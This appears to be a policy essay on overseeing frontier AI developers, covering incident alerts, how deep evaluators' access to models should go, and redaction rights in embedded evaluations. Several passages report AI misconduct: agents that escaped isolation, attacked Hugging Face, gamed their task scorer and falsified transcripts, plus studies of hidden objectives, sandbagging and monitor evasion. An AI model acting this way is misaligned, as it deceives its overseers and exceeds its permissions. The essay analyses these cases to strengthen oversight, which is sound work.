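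A regulator may take weeks to understand an incident that another developer's engineers would recognize at once. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. That disclosure may have prompted them to check their own records, and a private alert in May or early July might have prompted them to check sooner.

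In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Membership is voluntary, and the agreement gives governments and outside developers no right to see that information.

Alerts about capabilities need more care than alerts about flaws. A message that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software helps others prepare, but it also reveals to rivals how far ahead the sender is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. The sender could limit the alert to the method of attack, the software affected and the fix. A neutral clearing house could remove the sender's name, although with so few members the others might guess it.

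Lawyers also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work needn't wait for one.

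The companies have a good answer to at least part of this, since American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives can publicly hold the same opinion without having made one. Alerts are also much easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because a slowdown limits what customers can buy, while an alert about a security flaw makes everyone's products safer. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

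Whether companies need a formal exemption is less clear. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let the largest companies use safety meetings to coordinate against smaller rivals, and it might be hard to repeal. But guidance only indicates what regulators will do, so it wouldn't have stopped the plaintiffs in September, who were private subscribers, from suing.

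A legal duty to send alerts would avoid much of this problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. The law could require companies to copy the regulator on each alert and forbid any mention of prices, release dates or training plans. Agreements on the pace of development would then be debated separately, which seems right, since they carry far more antitrust risk.

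### Alerts across borders

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could probably claim to have kept its promise if it sent a vague alert to one other signatory a month after an incident.

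Britain wants to go further when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could reach the main governments missing from the Paris Call, but such a broad membership will make it hard to agree on anything precise. A modest version would be worth having if it set one definition of a serious incident, one deadline and a contact office in each country.

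Governments can already share some reports without a new treaty. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. European regulators may soon hold reports about American models that would be useful to the US government. Before sending these reports, the regulators would want to know which American office will read them and whether it can keep them from the White House. Nobody outside the US government can currently say whether CAISI could do that.

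## How deep an evaluator's access must go

A regulator that doubts a developer's report can send evaluators to test the model, but someone must decide how much access they get. Deeper access lets evaluators answer harder questions, but it gives them more information that they could leak. The European code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice.

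### From replies to company records

| What the evaluator can use | A question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Does the model do this when asked? | Whether an untried prompt would get a different result |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to answering differently? | Why it leaned that way |
| Internal activity | Does the model register something that its reply leaves out? | Whether the evaluator has read the signal correctly |
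| Weights, with the right to train the model further | What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | Whether it was hiding that ability |
| Training data | Where might a behavior have come from? | Whether the model learned it |
| Company records, such as code, logs and internal tests | What happened in an incident, and did staff follow the rules? | What the model would do next time |

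A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Suppose it would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only replies needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can read that answer's probability from a single query.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor may find examples of pandering in the model's replies, but finding none would prove little. It would be much better evidence that the model doesn't pander if its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its reply, were the same for conservative and liberal users.

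People often call access to replies "black-box", access to everything inside the model "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". These names are risky in a contract because experts use them differently, so a drafter should instead list the items an evaluator can access. Charnock and colleagues count the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model.

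Evaluators who get deeper access don't always get shallower access too. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days in OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could study what the agents had done but not test whether that model would do it again.

### The case against relying on replies

As of 2024, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on queries, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that year that queries alone weren't enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can prove that a model has a flaw, but they can't rule out flaws because nobody can try every prompt. A developer that knows the tests can also train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

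An evaluator with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model closest to failure, instead of guessing. Researchers used this method on open models to design some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they didn't have. Evaluators who can train a model further can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, since a few harmful examples can undo much of that training.

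Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that a useful audit requires at least access to a model's replies. This access works whatever the model's design, and the results describe how the system actually behaves. Their position is compatible with the view that such access isn't enough, because a minimum needn't be sufficient. But a drafter can't tell from either position how much more an auditor learns from each extra kind of access.

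### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure this in November 2026. They varied three things together: access to the model, the number of queries, and the auditor's computing power. Their method goes as follows:

1. Choose something to measure, and collect models for which the right answer is known.
2. Build a simulated auditor, a small neural network that learns to estimate the answer from whatever it can see.
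3. Train and test it with every combination of access, queries and size. Size (the network's number of parameters) stands for computing power.
4. Repeat each combination 64 times with different random draws.
5. Join the combinations that score equally well. The result is a level curve.

A level curve joins combinations of access and queries that give equally good audits, just as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. Queries can replace access if one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, but not if an auditor with shallow access falls short of the curve however many queries they make.

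The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, and the auditor had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and allowing more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough to use them.

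A fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it without the company opening the model, though this takes many queries. If approval rates are near 50%, an auditor who simply compares them would need about 5,000 queries per group to get the standard error of the difference down to one percentage point.

The second task was to catch a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the auditor on how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, seeing the model's raw output score added 0.08, seeing the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another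 0.05. Seeing the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger auditor rarely helped.

The simulated developer substituted answers that the model had given with similar confidence. In an earlier version, it didn't match confidence, and an evaluator could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw output score alone. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends partly on how hard the developer is trying to cheat.

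### Lies, and where queries can replace access

The third task used four open language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Each model judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive. One of Llama's deceptive replies was that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of cuisine. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

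These are the average scores for the largest auditor, on the same scale as before:

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also output probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Access to one layer makes a large difference, but five more add very little. Computing power matters even less, since an auditor 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher.

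Whether extra transcripts can replace that one layer depends on the model:

| Model | Score with 100 transcripts and one layer | Transcripts needed to match it without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | About 1,000 (0.856) |
| Gemma | 0.930 | About 3,000 (0.932) |
| Llama | 0.936 | Over 3,000 (0.915 at 3,000) |
| Qwen | 0.983 | Over 3,000 (0.884 at 3,000) |

On Mistral, a company could refuse access to the layer and still let the auditor reach that level of accuracy by offering ten times as many transcripts. But even with 3,000 transcripts, the auditor reached only 0.883 without the layer, about what it reached with 180 transcripts and the layer. On Qwen, extra transcripts could not replace access to the layer, so a rule based on tests of one model could be badly wrong for another. The largest sets of transcripts reused the same few hundred statements, so more varied questions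 might have helped more.

Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another, which seems to contradict these results. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a million random queries have only a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Queries can replace deeper access when ordinary replies contain the evidence, but a backdoor doesn't show up in replies until a prompt contains the trigger.

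### Kinds of lie the auditor hadn't seen

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same auditors on new kinds of lie. With the most transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking a different answer from the one it normally gave. More access didn't always help:

| Model | Reply text | With probabilities | With all six layers |
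|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mistral | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Deep access still helped with other lies. When Qwen falsely denied knowing an answer, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. But for auditors with access to the model's internals, training on more transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new lies.

The likely explanation is that the auditors learned the signs of one kind of lie too closely. The auditors never read the instruction to deceive, but the researchers recorded the models' internal activity while that instruction was in force. The auditors may therefore have partly learned to recognize models following an instruction to lie. If so, the large gain from the first layer also overstates how much an evaluator would gain when testing a model that lies without being told to.

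The experiments have other limits. The small classifiers took five inputs and learned from synthetic data, and the language models were far weaker than today's frontier models. The simulated auditors learned from labeled examples, which a real evaluator often won't have, and they couldn't choose a question in response to an earlier answer as a person would. A better method might also get more information from the same access. Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to weights, training data or company records.

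### Searching for planted faults

Some of the evidence on how much access evaluators need comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. Anthropic ran one with four teams in 2025, using a model it had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. A team with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but a team limited to the public interface didn't.

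This result is stronger evidence for giving evaluators training data than for white-box access, which people often cite it to support. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. Weights alone might not have been enough. Only one team lacked the data, so it is also hard to separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck.

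Later work makes the case for internal access look weaker. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse. They helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit and often hurt on the harder ones. The investigator sometimes neglected these tools, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

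The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might use internal access better. The best tool also required the investigator to control the exact format of the text, which a chat window doesn't allow, so a rule that grants only "the public interface" could exclude that tool.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who could see only a model's replies did much better on models that readily voiced their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that didn't readily voice its bias might be a better test of whether auditors need deeper access.

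In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. The auditors examined five models, some of which were sandbagging. With access to the models' replies and internal activity, they classified only one correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

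Training on a single correct example brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed for this kind of training.

### What deep access could cost a company

Companies have reasons to resist giving evaluators deep access, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that they have become more restrictive as competition has grown. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim looks reasonable for finding fairness gaps but wrong for finding backdoors.

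The most serious concern is that an evaluator could copy the model. To prevent this, the weights can stay on the company's servers while evaluators run tests through an interface. In one version, evaluators get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and send the tests to the company to run on the real one. Sealed computing would help guard against the company running them on the wrong model. Output probabilities can also expose a model's size, and certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

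A company may be able to give an evaluator much less than full access. The lie experiments compressed each layer's activity to 256 numbers per reply. For 3,000 replies and one layer, that is 768,000 numbers, about a hundred-thousandth of the number of weights in Llama. Nobody could rebuild the model from so little, though the evaluator would need some way to check that the numbers were real.

Trade secrets that an evaluator can memorize are harder to protect. Companies can use temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, logs of every file opened, and confidentiality agreements. They can also divide the work so that no evaluator sees everything. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since developers regularly try to hire one another's researchers. The comparison is fair, except perhaps for evaluators who work with several developers. A waiting period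 before evaluators can join a rival would reduce the risk.

Deep access can also expose users' private conversations, mainly through logs and training data. The company could remove names and let evaluators count the conversations that match a search, then open individual ones only if a count looks suspicious. This works less well when the details matter, for example in an investigation of how a chatbot responded to a suicidal user. In such cases, a few cleared evaluators could read the original conversation on site.

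Finally, access takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person at the company. They think developers could already offer output probabilities, further training of the model and details of their safeguards without much security risk. Evaluators also need time to use what they get. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

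### Choosing a level

Charnock and colleagues would match the depth of access mainly to the model, with replies for a minor update and deeper access for a large jump in ability. That is a sensible default, but the question matters more. Even a very dangerous model needs only queries for a fairness check, and a minor update could contain a backdoor. A drafter could choose as follows:

1. Write down the question and how certain the answer must be.
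2. Decide where the evidence would appear, using the first table in this section.
3. Start with the shallowest access that includes that evidence, and calculate how many queries it would take.
4. Try the method on models with known faults, including kinds of fault that its designers haven't seen.
5. If it fails, add the least revealing item that could fix the problem. A summary of one layer comes before all the layers, and training on the company's servers comes before a copy of the weights.
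6. List the items, the time and the protections in the contract, with a right to go deeper if the results are ambiguous.

A regulator who wants to know whether a model is hiding its hacking ability can learn little from the model's replies, because a model that hides the ability may respond just like one that lacks it. Evaluators could ask to train the model on a few correct solutions to hacking tasks, on the company's own servers, and then test it again. This might not show whether the model had been hiding anything, but it would give them a better estimate of how well it can hack, which is probably what the regulator needs to decide on safeguards.

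## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Evaluators can have all the access they need and still be unable to publish what they find. The developers that gave them access in 2026 usually kept a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Companies want this right because a good report contains many details that rivals could use. But readers then have to decide how far to trust a report that the company under review has edited.

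### Three sets of terms

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, into its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned.

On August 12, METR began an eleven-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many details of how the assessment worked.

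OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests whether models work secretly against their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects details of the other three agreements.

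| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, mostly about July 7 to 13 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Apollo: covert subversion by models. Goodfire: internal activity during training. METR: misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
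| Access | Over 1,000 unredacted transcripts, plus data on request | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews; no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Selected models, training records and transcripts; limited contact with staff |
| Duration | Six days on site | August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
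| Payment | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Apollo: confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce: any non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| Right to reveal redactions | Yes, with wording agreed where possible | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce: yes, including the effect on their conclusions |
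| Who chose the evaluator | OpenAI, by agreement | Anthropic, by agreement | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |

In all three cases the company decided whom to admit. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, though METR's record suggests that it can resist this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about models automating research in its February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it relied on other evidence to reach that conclusion and found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but METR is well known and takes no payment, so a smaller evaluator that depends on fees might behave differently.

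METR published both its original review and a version updated for changes that Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. This practice is worth writing into contracts because it lets a company correct its report without erasing the evidence that the report needed correcting.

### A nearly uncensored report with a narrow scope

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for ways to fool the program that scored their tasks. The published report quotes the agents' private reasoning, and its opening lines state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

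But the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. A company that controls an investigation's scope can keep a subject out of the report without redacting anything. Almost nothing in this report was blacked out, yet it contains little about whether OpenAI should have stopped its agents sooner.

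OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators responded by making corrections and editing structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They were free to refuse, and an outside reader often improves a draft. But emphasis and tone affect how worried readers will be, and nobody else can see the original draft. A contract could let evaluators publish the company's comments, or limit those comments to errors and confidential material.

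Even unredacted records need checking, because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such false entries. All the falsification they saw was small, but an evaluator should still have the right to compare transcripts with other records, such as network logs.

### What Anthropic removed

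At Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number:

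| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it.

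METR could publish all of this and its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Outsiders therefore cannot check some of the published conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If the acceleration had come from buying more chips, the case that AI was speeding up its own development would be much weaker. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need Anthropic's compute figures, which the company considers too sensitive to publish.

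When most of the evidence is missing, the main figure gets nearly all the attention. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covered only well-specified tasks.

The assessment also shows how loosely people use the phrase "employee-like access". Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR such access on October 15, about nine weeks into the eleven-week assessment. METR may have had less access for most of that time, and according to Lorica it never had unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic had also promised that it could not veto the evaluators' conclusions, which Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic. That promise held, but it did not protect the evidence behind the conclusions.

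### What a reader of the public report would have believed

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

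Anthropic thought the speed-up was close to two and wasn't sure whether it was above or below. Someone who read only the public version would have believed that it was below two and that the company was sure of it. The difference matters because METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's later figures also leave the answer open. Suppose that AI caused 80% of the increase above the old rate. An overall acceleration of 1.9 then implies that AI alone sped things up by a factor of

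1 + 0.8 x (1.9 - 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.44 at the top. These October figures measure progress on tests, so they can't establish what was true in July, but they support the more uncertain wording.

The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, which was below two, but left out the doubt. It is hard to see how that doubt was a trade secret. Rivals already knew from the public version that the speed-up was significant and that Anthropic put it below two. Learning that it might be slightly above two wouldn't have helped them train anything.

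METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, by Jurkovic and colleagues, found a similar gap. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

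In both cases the public version made Anthropic look better than the private one did. That doesn't prove anyone was trying to mislead. An example of a model evading a monitor is embarrassing, but could also help an attacker do the same. An honest company that removes only dangerous details will therefore tend to remove more bad news than good, so readers should expect some bias even if they trust the company's motives.

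The wording of the redaction right doesn't fully explain what Anthropic cut. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but cut nothing. In November, when it couldn't block the main conclusions, it cut most of the best evidence. The difference is probably due to the subject, because an account of how a company speeds up its research is almost a set of instructions for its rivals. Drafters can expect the heaviest redactions in reports on AI research itself.

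### What a redaction statement can do

METR now exercises its right to reveal redactions by putting a redaction summary statement at the top of its reports. Readers can learn from it whether the company's deletions were closer to a minor detail, such as a customer's name, or to the main reason for concern. They can't learn this from an ordinary censored report.

The statements also differ from one report to the next, which makes them more useful. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The August statement on OpenAI was much the same. The November statement on Anthropic was a warning, and readers could recognize it as one because METR doesn't attach one to every report.

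An example with invented numbers shows what the statement adds. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The published evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is safe, so the reader lowers the estimate to about 3.6%. The redacted evidence is six times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous, so someone who sees both ends up at about 18%. A gap of that size is quite possible when a company removes the most informative material.

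If the statement says only that the redacted evidence was important, the reader learns not to rely on 3.6% but can't tell whether the right number is higher or lower. The evaluator can fix this by adding one sentence saying whether the redacted evidence made it more worried or less worried than the published evidence alone would have. METR did roughly this in October when it described how the withheld examples had changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring. I think every statement should include this.

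A redaction statement has several limits. Readers have to trust the evaluator, because nobody else can compare the two versions. The statement adds little for a competitor who regards METR as too close to Anthropic. The company may also have influenced the wording. Wijk and colleagues worked with OpenAI to find language both sides could accept, though they could still warn readers about any important redaction they had no agreed way to describe. METR also found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret.

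The statement doesn't cover evidence that the evaluator never saw, either. A company that withholds a file from the start has no need to redact it. Evaluators may also leave out passages that they expect the company to delete, and then there is no redaction to report. Transluce will partly address this by publishing which access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected Transluce's conclusions.

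### The companies' reasons

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Companies have reason to fear leaks to rivals. If a report explained which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research most, other developers could copy them within weeks. But redaction only keeps secrets out of the published report. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may learn secrets from two direct competitors. Separate teams for each company and cooling-off periods would reduce that risk, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. A company that feels more secure about an evaluator's staff has a weaker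 case for redacting the evaluator's reports.

Some facts can be published in a safer form. Anthropic could let an evaluator publish the ratio between this year's growth in compute and last year's without giving either amount. It could also let METR name a kind of evidence, such as staff surveys, and say which conclusion it supported. This would give readers most of what matters while revealing much less to rivals than the figures would.

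Financial dependence is another difficulty. Anthropic holds that an independent evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm, to evaluate it, and that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture will find it harder than METR did to call a client's evidence inadequate.

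### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

The November agreements give outside evaluators less than the "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems that Sam Altman promised on September 12. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

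Apollo's terms, for example, require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

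A sensible reason to require confirmation is that an engineer may be wrong or repeating a rumor. Approval in advance is harder to defend, because an employee who knows about a problem will often not be on the list and may not want the company to know about the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible. But the Accord calls for much less than Altman promised, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement doesn't mention that pledge. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because anyone can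 compare an evaluator's access with an employee's.

The agreements look better on access to models. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The deal in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training and internal use as well as testing. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will get selected snapshots of models in training, along with relevant training data and monitoring records. METR will choose its own priorities within the training run it studies. Both arrangements are real improvements over a week's access to a finished model.

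The worst clause stops Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. An internal model did most of the hacking in July, and Wijk and colleagues were able to publish a good deal about its behavior in August. Transluce's terms would bar it from publishing comparable findings. OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because results on an unreleased model can show rivals how far ahead it is. But outsiders also have the least other evidence about these models. The full report will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027.

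Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An arrangement like this may be useful for safety, but it shouldn't satisfy a company's legal duty to admit evaluators.

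### Terms to write into the contract

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. That would make it much easier to compare evaluators' terms. But reporting bad terms doesn't improve them, so a drafter also needs to decide what the terms should be.

| Term | What speaks against it |
|---|---|
| The contract lists the grounds for redaction and excludes embarrassment | Nobody can list every secret in advance, so companies will want a catch-all |
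| The company replaces a deleted figure with a range or ratio where possible | Rivals may be able to combine several ranges and work out the figure |
| Each report gives its scope, refused requests, and which way the redacted evidence pointed | A refused request can reveal that something exists |
| The evaluator may publish the company's comments on the draft | The company may comment less, and miss errors |
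| The company has ten working days to request redactions | A rushed reviewer may miss a secret, and nobody can withdraw it once it is out |
| Any employee may talk to evaluators, and the company must confirm or deny a claim within a week | Employees may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the assessment |
| Evaluators may describe how internal models behave, without giving capability scores | Rivals learn that a new model exists |
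| The company may reject evaluators only for security risks or conflicts of interest | It may have to admit people it distrusts |
| A common fund pays evaluators | The largest contributors may try to control it |
| The company can't end an assessment because of its findings | It must still be able to remove someone who breaks security rules, and its motive may be hard to prove |

The ten-day limit looks realistic. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29 and published on November 5, so the last stage of review took no more than a week, though Anthropic may have started reading drafts earlier.

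Someone also has to settle disagreements between the two sides. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, but it is still part of the organization whose secrets and reputation are at stake.

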